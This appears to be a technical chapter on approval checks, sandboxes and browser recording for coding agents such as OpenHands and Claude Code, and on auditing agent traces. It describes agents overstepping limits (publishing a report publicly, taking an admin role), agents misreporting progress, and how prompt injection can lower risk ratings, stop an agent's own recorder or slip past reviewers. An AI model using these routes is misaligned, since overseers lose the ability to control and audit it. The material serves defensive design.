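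An approval check can take account of what the user wants, which a sandbox cannot. Deleting a directory may be the purpose of one task but cause serious damage in another, and the kernel receives the same system calls in both. However, a reviewer can misjudge a command, even one it judged correctly the day before.

### Risk levels and the waiting state in OpenHands

Wang and colleagues describe how OpenHands divides the check between two components. The `SecurityAnalyzer` rates each proposed action as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and the `ConfirmationPolicy` uses that rating to determine whether the action needs the user's approval.

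OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* lists three policies for deciding which actions need approval. `AlwaysConfirm` requires approval for every action, and `NeverConfirm` for none. `ConfirmRisky` requires it for actions at or above a risk threshold, which is high by default but which the developer can lower. By default, it also requires approval for actions with unknown risk, since "unknown" means only that the analyzer could not judge the action. The developer has to set both an analyzer and a policy, because adding an analyzer does not change when OpenHands requests approval.

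If an action needs approval, the agent pauses before running the command and enters a state called `WAITING_FOR_CONFIRMATION`. If the user approves, the run continues. If the user rejects the action, the agent receives the rejection with any reason the user gave, and can try something safer.

Suppose the agent in the running example reads a source file, installs the missing package and later tries to delete an old directory outside the workspace. OpenHands' *Security* gives file reading as an example of low risk and file deletion as an example of high risk. Installing a package is harder to rate because it normally involves network access, and a sample policy in the OpenHands guide rates package installation as medium risk but network access as high.

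| Command | Likely rating | Threshold high (default) | Threshold medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat src/reader.py` | Low | Runs | Runs |
| `pip install` with the package's name | Medium or high | Runs if rated medium | Asks |
| `rm -rf ~/old-data` | High | Asks | Asks |

With the default threshold, OpenHands may therefore run a stranger's code without asking.

### When the agent rates its own actions

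OpenHands' built-in analyzer, `LLMSecurityAnalyzer`, has the model that proposes an action rate its risk. It adds a required field, `security_risk`, to every tool that can change something. The model fills in this field in the same reply as the command, so no extra model call is needed, and the analyzer passes the value to the policy. The OpenHands guide also says the analyzer uses a separate model, but the architecture page and Wang and colleagues' paper both describe self-rating, and Barbaste and colleagues found the same in the source code.

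Self-rating works best when the model identifies an action as drastic but judges that the task calls for it. In the running example, the model would probably rate the deletion as high risk, giving the user a chance to notice the path. Self-rating works less well when the model has the facts wrong. If it mistakes a shared directory for its own temporary one, it may rate the deletion as low risk.

Prompt injection can affect both the proposed command and its risk rating, because one model produces both from the same messages. OpenHands' own demonstration shows how easily an instruction can determine the rating. To trigger a confirmation prompt, its sample script tells the agent to print "hello world" and mark this harmless action as high risk. A web page could similarly include an instruction to give a low rating. Even without such an instruction, the model may rate a malicious command as low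 risk if a documentation page presents it as a routine installation step.

OpenHands acknowledges that the model can be manipulated, and offers analyzers that do not depend on it. One searches for known danger signs such as `rm -rf`, and another applies rules to combinations, such as a download passed straight to a program that executes it. OpenHands also supports a service from the security company Gray Swan that scores the pending action together with the conversation. An ensemble analyzer can combine these and use the highest rating, so a manipulated "low" rating from the agent cannot override a "high" from a fixed rule.

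The fixed rules ignore text beyond the first 30,000 characters, and they can miss a command disguised with similar-looking letters from another alphabet. The analyzers only rate actions, so a high-risk command still runs under `NeverConfirm`.

### Fixed rules and command parsing

The simplest rules look for certain text in a command. OpenHands' guide includes a short analyzer, as a teaching example, that rates any command containing `rm -rf`, `sudo` or `chmod 777` as high risk, any containing `curl`, `wget` or `git clone` as medium, and everything else as low. Rules like these can miss risky commands that don't contain the listed text. `rm -r -f` deletes the same files as `rm -rf` but is rated low, and `pip install` is also rated low.

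Barbaste and colleagues' source-code study compared more careful versions in other tools. Codex's rules match the beginning of a command and allow it, forbid it or prompt the user. A rule's author can add examples of commands that should match, such as `git status`, and commands that should not, such as `git push`. Codex tests these examples when it loads the rules file, which exposes a badly written rule before the agent can use it.

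OpenCode parses each command into its grammatical parts, so when a command would delete something outside the project, it can pick out the path and ask the user first. Parsing also keeps permissions narrow. If the user chooses "always allow" for a `git commit` command, the permission covers other commits but not other Git commands. By default, though, OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project, so it would ask about the deletion in the running example but not about the package.

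Hermes refuses twelve kinds of command, including formatting a disk, even if the user has turned approvals off. It reads the approval setting only once, at startup, so an injected instruction cannot change it during the run. It also checks commands against 47 other patterns, after undoing common disguises such as quotation marks that split up a command's name.

Fixed rules are fast, and text on a web page can't change how they classify a command. However, they cover only what their writers anticipated, and the user usually has to decide on the remaining commands.

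### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when a question seems worth reading.

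Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented in the later figure. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers may do better on their own machines.

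Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code it is given. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interruptions can catch an agent that is slowly going off course, but they come too late to prevent a deletion that takes less than a second.

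### A separate reviewing model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most approval prompts with review by a second model. File reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the second model unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode ignores broader rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the agent bypass the review.

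The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad command, or the tools' output, which could include text planted in a web page. In the running example, the documentation page could mislead the agent but not the model that checks its commands. The drawback is that the reviewer cannot tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

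The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. Anthropic measured each stage on real and synthetic actions.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
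| Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but the misses roughly triple. The miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions (ones that go beyond what the user authorised), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, it took an instruction to clean up a pull request as consent to overwrite the branch's history.

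When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the run.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the reviewer missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic makes the product and chose the comparison, but doubts about the testers' motivation can't reasonably explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November. Runs without a user still started in manual mode.

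Codex has a similar reviewer, called Guardian, which checks commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. Barbaste and colleagues report that it rejects a command if the model takes too long or returns a malformed answer.

Trajectory Labs' prompt injection tests for Anthropic also included Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so the review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without any review. Auto mode's perfect score in these tests is therefore mostly due to the models' own resistance, and is little evidence of what the reviewer adds. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

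### What the text of a command leaves out

Every check described so far works mainly from text, and the text of a command may not reveal what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles the project again. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" does, so the same command can delete the build directory in one project and the source code and Git history in another.

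Installing a package presents the same problem, because a `pip install` command doesn't show whether the package is malicious. Claude Code's reviewer can assess a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session because the script appears in the agent's tool calls, but the code inside a downloaded package doesn't appear there.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records its system calls. It condenses the record into a report of at most 8 kilobytes on changed files, attempted connections, output, and reads of sensitive files. A separate model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason for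 the rejection.

In one recorded case, an agent ran `check-deps.py`, a script meant to check a project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read the `.env` file and tried to connect to three outside addresses. Caper blocked it. An installer that searched for the cloud token in the running example would leave similar traces.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. On 682 tasks with various kinds of harm, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. The second benchmark hid the harm inside a tool the agent was asked to run, and the rates were 7.8% for Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper wrongly blocked one of the 102 safe versions. Reviewers that relied on text tended to treat the safe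 and dangerous versions alike.

The same team built Caper and the second benchmark, and each system attempted each task only once. Still, the twins are a convincing test, because a reviewer that is given only the request and the command cannot tell them apart. A trial run can also miss malicious code that waits until after the trial to act, and Caper's rollback, like any other, cannot undo effects outside the sandbox.

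### Whether a strong sandbox makes approvals unnecessary

There is little reason to ask someone to approve a command that can damage only a disposable copy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because Claude Code then asked only when a command tried to reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic also provides a container set-up in which the agent can run without approvals. Brennan calls confirmation prompts a "stopgap" that makes agents much less useful without adding much security.

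An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 supports this view. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes would have no grounds to block this, since the user supplied the instruction. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

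The counterargument is that a useful sandbox has openings. In one case that Anthropic describes, a malicious file in the workspace of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account through the model provider's own domain, the opening described in the previous section. Approval prompts probably would not have helped, because few users would refuse a request to that domain. Anthropic instead added a proxy that accepts only the session's own credential, so the case supports narrowing the channels more than it supports adding approvals.

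The case for review is stronger when an agent can do something the user did not ask for. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped several such actions inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Another time, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Tighter permissions could have prevented some of these actions, but a developer cannot foresee every case, and a sandbox has no information about what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

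Approvals can also weaken a sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a tired user can let a command run outside the sandbox with one click. Anthropic's first version of Cowork had no such process, and nobody could grant an exception during a run.

### Which actions to allow, ask about or refuse

A workable rule is to allow an action if its effects stay in the sandbox and the developer can discard them. The agent should ask before it changes anything outside the sandbox or does something irreversible. The harness should refuse actions that the task could not reasonably require.

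| Decision | Actions |
|---|---|
| Allow | Reading and editing the workspace copy, running tests, installing packages from an allowed index when no secrets are present |
| Ask | Pushing a branch, deploying, changing remote data, contacting a new domain |
| Refuse | Sending secrets out, deleting files outside the workspace, changing the agent's own permissions, switching off logging |

In the running example, the agent can therefore read the source file and install the package without asking, as long as it runs in the restricted sandbox from the previous section. On the developer's own laptop, the installation should need approval, and the developer should look up the package before deciding, because it is hard to judge the package from the command alone. The harness should refuse the deletion outside the workspace in both cases. If the old directory must be deleted, the developer can do it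 by hand.

The sandbox should enforce the refusals wherever it can, since an agent can often phrase a forbidden command in a way the rules miss. Approval prompts should be rare and describe the command's effect, such as which commits will go to which repository. If nobody is there to answer, the harness should treat "ask" as "refuse", as OpenCode does in unattended runs.

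## Recording what the agent does in a web browser

Sandbox limits and approvals take effect before or during a run, but afterwards the developer may need to know which web pages influenced the code, or whether the agent sent anything to a site. Verifiable browsing leaves records that let someone who did not watch the run establish what the agent requested, what the sites returned and what the agent did.

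Someone checking the agent's work needs to know what the agent asked the browser to do, what the site returned, and what the harness showed the model. In the running example, suppose the developer accepts the risk and lets the agent open the package's documentation site instead of giving it a saved copy. The agent requests one address. The site redirects the browser and returns a page, and the browser also loads scripts and images from other servers. The harness extracts the text and passes part of it to the model. If the agent then calls a function that doesn't exist, it may have opened the page for the wrong version, the site may have been wrong, or the sentence it needed may have been in the part the model never received.

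Opening the page again later won't settle the question, because the site may have changed and some sites send different content to different visitors.

### The DOM, the accessibility tree and the screenshot

A browser turns a page's HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of all the page's elements. Scripts can change this tree after the page loads. The browser derives the accessibility tree, a simpler version for screen readers and similar software, from the DOM. According to Cloudflare, which rents out browsers for automation, the accessibility tree includes each element's role, name and value. A link might have the role "link" and the name "Supported formats". A screenshot is a picture of the page as the browser drew it.

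These versions of a page often disagree.

| Content | DOM | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| White text on a white background | Yes | Usually | Not visibly |
| Text that the page hides completely | Yes | No | No |
| A label meant only for screen readers | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chart that a script draws on a canvas | Only an empty element | Usually not | Yes |
| Text further down the page | Yes | Yes | Only in a full-page screenshot |

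An attacker can exploit these differences. If the documentation page contains an instruction in white text, an agent that works from extracted text may read it, while a reviewer looking at a screenshot sees an ordinary page and no reason for the agent's next action. An instruction inside an image reaches only agents that receive images.

The version of the page that the model receives is often configurable. AgentLab, a framework for testing web agents, has an agent that can work from the accessibility tree alone or with a screenshot. A record of the page therefore needs to include the harness's output to show what the model received.

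### OpenHands' browser tools

OpenHands V0 controlled Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, through the Playwright library. Wang and colleagues took the browser actions, such as navigating, clicking, typing and scrolling, from BrowserGym, a research toolkit for web agents. The model wrote each action as a short piece of code, for example `goto("https://docs.example.org")`. The browser environment ran the code and returned an observation.

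OpenHands stored the screenshot, the DOM and the accessibility tree in separate fields of its browser observation, and produced a shorter text from the observation for the model. Someone who has both the observation and the shorter text can compare the page with what the model received.

V1 instead has a `BrowserToolSet`, which OpenHands' *Browser Use* describes as built on browser-use, another library for controlling browsers. The model calls one of 14 tools with structured arguments. Ten handle pages and tabs, two read and set cookies and other stored data, and two start and stop a session recording.

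To read a page, the agent can request its content as Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. It can also request the browser's state, which includes the elements it can click or type in. The state includes a screenshot only if the agent asks for one, so a V1 log may contain no picture of any page.

### The documentation lookup, step by step

OpenHands' *Get Conversation Event* sets out the fields that V1 records for each action and observation. The lookup in the running example could produce these entries:

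| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Open the site | `BrowserNavigateAction` with the address | Text result or error |
| Find the right link | `BrowserGetStateAction`, `include_screenshot: false` | Page elements and their index numbers |
| Follow the link | `BrowserClickAction`, `index: 12` | Text result or error |
| Read the page | `BrowserGetContentAction`, `start_from_char: 0` | The page's text as Markdown |
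| Read further | `BrowserGetContentAction`, `start_from_char: 20000` | Text from that position on |

Each observation gives the identifier of the action that produced it. The click contains only the number 12, however, so a reader has to check the preceding state observation to learn which link the agent clicked.

The log is a very good record of what the agent asked for, but a weaker record of what the site returned. A browser observation has fields for text or images, an error flag, a screenshot and the location of any longer output saved separately, but none for redirects, response codes or a page's background requests. The folder with the longer output needs to be archived with the log, or part of a page may be missing.

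The observation is a good guide to what the model was shown, but the condenser may later replace it with a summary. For a more direct record, the developer can turn on `log_completions`, which logs the data for each model call. In a remote conversation, OpenHands streams this log to the developer's script instead of writing it to a file in the container. For models served through the vLLM software, another event type can record the exact tokens the model received.

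The action event also has a summary of about ten words and a field for the model's thinking. Both come from the model, so they can help explain an action but are not independent evidence of what happened.

### Session recording with rrweb

A session recording is a replayable record of changes to a web page and of the mouse, keyboard and scrolling events on it. OpenHands makes these recordings with rrweb, an open-source JavaScript library. rrweb saves a full snapshot of the DOM and then records each change to it. By default, a replay needs every recorded event, so a missing file can corrupt the rest of the replay. rrweb can optionally take a new full snapshot at regular intervals, which limits the damage.

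According to OpenHands' *Browser Session Recording*, the agent starts a recording with `browser_start_recording` and ends it with `browser_stop_recording`. OpenHands then saves the events as JSON files in the conversation's persistence directory. The guide's sample script looks for them in a timestamped folder whose name begins with `recording-`, under a path set by the constant `BROWSER_RECORDING_OUTPUT_DIR`. It is safer to find that folder in a trial run before relying on it, especially if Docker deletes the container afterwards.

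The developer can replay the files with rrweb-player, which rebuilds the page in a browser and has a timeline and speed controls. OpenHands also suggests an online viewer, but uploading a recording there could disclose private code or customer data. Running the player locally avoids this.

A replay can differ from the original page. By default, rrweb saves stylesheets but not image contents, so the player may have to fetch images from the original site, which could have changed or removed them. rrweb also leaves out canvas drawings and frames from other sites unless the developer turns on recording for them. White text on a white background is as invisible in the replay as it was on the page, so a reviewer has to search the JSON files to find it.

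### When the agent controls the recorder

The OpenHands example prompts the agent to start recording, visit two pages and stop recording. The script prints a warning if it finds no files afterwards, because the agent may not have completed the recording task. This works for debugging, where the agent has no reason to avoid the recorder and losing a recording is only an inconvenience.

Letting the agent start and stop its own recording is a serious weakness for an audit. The agent could forget to start, or run out of steps before it stops and saves the recording. A planted instruction could make it stop recording, send data to a site and start again, leaving two recordings that each look complete. An auditor should therefore compare the recording's start and stop times in the event log with the times of all browser actions. This exposes a gap but doesn't recover what happened on the page during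 it.

In the sample instructions for Mastra, another framework for building agents, the agent also starts and stops a video recording and adds a caption of about six words after each major action. The agent writes the captions itself, so they could give a false account of its work if it has been misled.

An OpenHands developer can register browser tools individually and leave out the one that stops a recording. The agent then can't use that tool to end the recording, but the developer needs other code to stop and save it. A better solution is for something other than the agent to start the recording.

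### A setting that records automatically

OpenHands can record browser sessions without any action by the agent. It supports OpenTelemetry, a standard for sending records of a program's activity to a monitoring service. Recording starts if the developer sets an API key for one such service, Laminar, in the environment variable `LMNR_PROJECT_API_KEY`. According to Laminar's *OpenHands SDK*, this needs no extra code and covers model calls, tool calls and replays of browser sessions. OpenHands can also send its traces to other services, such as Honeycomb and MLflow, but the automatic browser replays work only with Laminar.

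The setting has to reach the environment where the agent runs. When OpenHands tested its Docker web application, the application passed variables beginning with `LMNR_` into each sandbox but not the general OpenTelemetry variables. The sandbox's network rules also have to allow traffic to Laminar, which lets data leave the sandbox through a domain that strangers may also use. Developers can avoid sharing a domain by running Laminar themselves.

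Although recording is automatic, the recording code runs inside the container in a V1 Docker workspace. As with the event log, only data that has already left the container is safe from a hostile program running there. An agent could also use the shell to start a second browser that OpenHands' browser tools don't control.

### Services that record from outside

Some companies rent out browsers and run both the browser and its recorder on company machines. The agent's shell stays in its sandbox, so a malicious package in the sandbox cannot alter the recorder's files unless it obtains a credential for the service.

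Cloudflare added session recording to its rented browsers in April 2026 (Cloudflare, *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings*, 2026). The program that launches the browser must request recording when the session begins and cannot add it on reconnecting (Cloudflare, *Session recording*). If an agent uses the browser through MCP, the developer can request recording by putting `recording=true` in the connection address. The agent then has no tool for turning it off, provided it cannot edit the configuration or launch its own browser.

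Cloudflare records with rrweb and can also export network activity as a HAR (HTTP Archive) file, a standard JSON record of the requests a browser sent and the responses it received. Cloudflare keeps a separate recording for each tab and limits recordings to two hours. It deletes them after 30 days, so anyone who needs one for longer has to download it.

AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes a similar arrangement on Amazon's cloud. The developer enables recording when creating the browser and chooses a storage bucket in their own account. The recording includes DOM changes, user actions, console messages and network events. The guide describes batch uploads during the session, which should preserve most of the record if the session crashes, but it also mentions an upload at the end. The developer should not give the agent credentials for the bucket.

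Other services record video. Kernel, which sells video replays, argues that rebuilding a page from DOM changes can lose information and miss important transitions. This is consistent with rrweb's known gaps, such as canvas drawings, but video doesn't capture a page's hidden text for searching. Browserbase records up to ten tabs as separate videos and is withdrawing its rrweb replays, which covered only the main tab.

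Time limits can create gaps in these recordings. Upstash stops a video after ten minutes, or sooner if there is no activity on screen for three minutes. A coding agent could easily read the documentation, spend four minutes editing and testing, and return to a browser that is no longer being recorded, unless the developer's program has started a new recording.

The developer can also put the recorder in the harness. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model requests browser actions, and the developer's program carries them out and must return a result for every call. That program can save each request and result regardless of what the model outputs. If the program runs outside the sandbox, the agent's commands can't reach the saved copy.

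A rented browser works well when a coding agent reads public documentation, but less well when the agent tests a web application running on the developer's laptop. The remote browser cannot open a local address without a tunnel, which would expose part of the laptop's network to the browser service.

### What each type of record contains

| Record | Shows | Misses | Storage | Private data at risk |
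|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | The agent's requests and the tools' replies | Background requests, and usually the page's appearance | Median of 380 KB in OpenHands' coding runs; more with screenshots | Typed text, page text, cookies the agent reads |
| Screenshots | The page's appearance at chosen moments | Hidden text and everything between pictures | Often hundreds of kilobytes each | Anything visible |
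| Video | The page's appearance over time | Hidden text and network requests | About 75 MB for ten minutes at 1 megabit per second | Anything visible, even briefly |
| Session recording | DOM changes, mouse, keyboard and scrolling | Canvas drawings and frames from other sites, by default | Small for static pages, large for pages that change constantly | Page text, and typed text unless masked |
| HAR file | Requests, responses and their times | The page's appearance and the model's input | Small without response contents, possibly many megabytes with them | Cookies, access tokens, submitted forms |

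The event log and the HAR file complement each other best. The log records what the agent asked for and what text it got back, while the HAR file records the traffic between browser and site. For example, the log might contain a click on "Save", and the HAR file the request that this click sent. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a benchmark for web agents, uses HAR files to capture this traffic. A HAR file can be incomplete, because some recorders leave out response contents and the standard format has no field for WebSocket messages.

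None of OpenHands' 14 browser tools produces a HAR file. The developer has to get one from the browser service or record the traffic in a proxy.

A session recording is easier for people to follow than either of these, so it helps them find the moment when something went wrong. Screenshots are worth adding where appearance matters, such as before the agent submits a form. Continuous video is seldom worth its size for documentation pages, but it can be the only good record of an application that draws on a canvas.

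### Pages fetched from the shell

A coding agent can access the web without a browser by running `curl`, writing a Python script that downloads documentation, or installing a package whose installer contacts a server. A browser recorder captures none of these requests, even if its files are well protected.

OpenHands logs shell commands with their exit codes and output. If the agent runs `curl` with a web page's address, the log contains the address and usually the page. If the agent adds `-o docs.html`, `curl` saves the page to a file, and the log contains the page's text only if the agent later opens that file. If a script fetches the page, the address may not appear in the command, and if a package's installer fetches it, the address may not appear anywhere in the log.

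If the browser runs in the sandbox, the egress proxy can fill most of this gap, because both shell and browser traffic pass through it. The proxy can save full requests and responses if it decrypts traffic; otherwise, it can save the host name, the time and the amount of data. It doesn't record pages fetched by an MCP server outside the sandbox, so that server needs its own log.

Alternatively, the developer can stop the shell from fetching documentation. With a rented browser, the sandbox's allowlist can include the browser service, the package index and the model proxy, but not the documentation site. The agent then has to read the site through the recorded browser. Traffic to the package index still needs a proxy log.

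### A recording procedure

The full procedure below is for runs that someone may have to audit. For everyday debugging, the event log and an occasional session recording are enough.

1. **Start the recorders before the agent.** The developer's script should start the proxy log and the browser recording, then send the task. It should refuse to continue if either fails. A short trial on a harmless page will show whether the files arrive and contain what the developer expects.

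2. **Capture the agent's side and the site's side.** The minimum is the event log, the model-call log, and a HAR file or decrypted proxy log. A session recording makes these easier to read. The script should copy events to a disk outside the sandbox as they arrive, along with any long outputs that OpenHands stores separately.

3. **Record the settings.** The reader needs the versions of the harness, browser and recorder, the masking rules, and the time limits. Without these, nobody can tell whether an empty area was blank on the page or whether the recorder left it out.

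4. **Align the clocks.** All times should be in UTC. A remote browser or virtual machine may have a slightly different clock from the harness, so the developer should find one event that appears in every record, such as the first page the agent opens. If the event log puts this action at 14:00:05.2 and the HAR file puts the resulting request at 14:00:03.9, the browser's clock is at least 1.3 seconds behind. A second comparison at the end of the run shows whether the difference has changed. Laminar keeps its replay and trace on a common timeline, so its users can skip this step for those two records.

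5. **Stop the recorders last.** The script should close the browser, wait for the recording to become available and check that it covers the last browser action. With Cloudflare, a request for the recording may fail briefly while the service finishes processing it.

6. **Redact a copy.** The developer should keep the original under restricted access and share only the redacted version. Cookies, authorisation headers, passwords and tokens in page addresses should all go. A consistent label such as `TOKEN_1` still lets a reader follow where the same credential appears.

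Not capturing secrets is safer than removing them later. The agent should use a test account where possible, and it doesn't need tools for reading and setting cookies if the task involves no login. OpenHands' secret registry masks registered secrets in tool outputs, but a website can issue a new session cookie that isn't in the registry. The recorded actions also include any text the agent types.

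Recorders differ in what they mask. rrweb masks password fields by default but records other typed text, whereas Cloudflare masks every input field. Laminar has separate masking options for text boxes, email addresses, telephone numbers and other inputs. OpenHands' recording guide doesn't mention masking, so its users should test with a dummy password and email address. On a site they don't control, they can't add rrweb's special labels to private elements, but rrweb also accepts rules that select elements by position or attributes.

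Masking can also remove evidence. The strictest mode in Datadog's *Session Replay Privacy Options* replaces all text with the letter X and hides images and links. This protects customers' details but makes it impossible to find an instruction planted in the page. For a public documentation page, the developer should mask typed text and credentials but leave the page's own text intact.

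## Checking a browsing record

Suppose an agent using a web shop reports, "I opened the product page and submitted the form." A reviewer who did not watch the run has to decide whether the records support this claim, but can't check it without knowing which product and which form the agent meant.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a method from professional auditing. Before reading any records, the reviewer decides which policy applies, which actions and period the claim covers, which records are needed and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". If the verdict is "undecidable", the reviewer names the missing record.

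The agent could make its statement checkable by saying that between 14:00 and 14:10 its browser loaded the page for product 123 and submitted the form to add one unit to the cart, and that the shop added the unit.

| Part of the statement | Evidence that would support it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the product page | A request for `/products/123` and a successful response | Browser recorder or proxy |
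| Submitted the form | A data-changing request with the right product and quantity | Browser recorder or proxy |
| The shop added the product | One unit of product 123 in the stored cart | The shop |

The agent's own account is the weakest evidence of what it did. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed web agents' failed runs. They relied first on the state of the site, then on screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer. They used the agent's notes only as a guide, because in some failed runs the agent wrote that it was nearly finished when it had missed a click or left a form unsaved.

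### How WebArena-Verified reads a trace

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow's corrected version, scores each run from a HAR file of the browser's traffic and a short JSON response in which the agent gives the type of task (retrieve, mutate or navigate), the outcome and any data it found.

According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has one check of the response and may have one or more checks of the network trace. Tasks that change data or open a particular page usually have a network check. Retrieval tasks may have none, and an agent can then pass by giving the right answer, whichever pages it opened.

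ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* describes the network check, which has three steps:

1. **Extract the relevant requests.** Browsers attach headers that mark a request as loading a new page. The evaluator uses these and the request's method to pick out navigation (GET) and changes to data (POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE).
2. **Normalise them.** The task's author can tell the evaluator to ignore parameters that vary between runs, such as a session number, and to compare dates as dates instead of as text. A placeholder such as `__SHOPPING__` stands for the site's address, which differs between installations.
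3. **Compare them with the expected event.** The evaluator compares the address, method and response code, and can also compare headers, query parameters and form values.

The defaults in ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* are an exact address, the GET method and response code 200, which suit page visits better than forms. A check for a submitted form has to specify the right method, usually POST, and often a different response code, because many sites respond with a redirect. Matching by prefix also needs care, since a rule for `/products/123` would accept `/products/1234`.

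### The product-page example

In ServiceNow's worked example, the agent has to open the page for item 123. The trace contains three requests, all of which received code 200:

| Order | Request |
|---|---|
| 1 | `GET /home` |
| 2 | `GET /search?q=item` |
| 3 | `GET /products/123` |

The author expects the last navigation to go to `/products/123`, with status code 200 and `/search` as the referer, the header that gives the page the browser came from. The evaluator finds that the third request's address and status code match. ServiceNow reports the result as a pass.

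But the printed events have no referer, so the example does not demonstrate that part of the check. A browser moving within one site would normally send the full address `/search?q=item` as the referer, which matches `/search` only if the evaluator ignores the query. Without the referer, the order of requests does not show that the agent followed a search result, because it could have entered the address directly.

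This trace supports the first half of the agent's statement, "I opened the product page", but not the second half, because it contains no data-changing request. If the reviewer knows that the trace is complete and that the form would have sent a request, the trace contradicts the second half.

Suppose the trace continues with `POST /cart`, carrying product 123 and quantity 1, and then `GET /cart`. The reviewer needs one check for the product page and another for the form. By default, the evaluator considers only the last event, which one of ServiceNow's two guides describes as the most recent event and the other as the most recent event that matches the address. Under the first description, the product-page check would fail this correct run because the browser ended on the cart page. Setting `last_event_only` to false avoids the problem, and the reviewer can then use the times in the HAR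 file to confirm that the browser requested the product page before submitting the form.

Checking for one expected request also doesn't rule out unexpected ones. A run that added the product and then deleted the customer's address could pass both checks. The reviewer should therefore list every data-changing request in the trace and find a reason for each.

### Scoring saved runs again

The evaluator needs only the two files, so it can score a run even after the website has gone. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* calls this network trace replay, although the scoring doesn't use a browser. If ServiceNow corrects a faulty check, researchers can apply the correction to old runs without paying for new ones. Each result includes the agent's answer before and after normalisation, which helps a reviewer find conversion errors. It also includes checksums (short fingerprints) of the evaluator's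 code and the task data, so readers can tell whether two scores come from the same version of both.

The checksums do not cover the trace. Anyone who edits the HAR file before scoring can obtain a pass with valid checksums.

New runs still need working websites. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded.

### What the audit of WebArena changed

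In the paper that introduced WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow reports auditing all 812 tasks. The team rewrote ambiguous instructions, corrected faulty checks and replaced searches for matching text with comparisons that account for data type. For the one baseline agent the team evaluated, these changes reduced false negatives (successful runs marked as failures) by about 11%.

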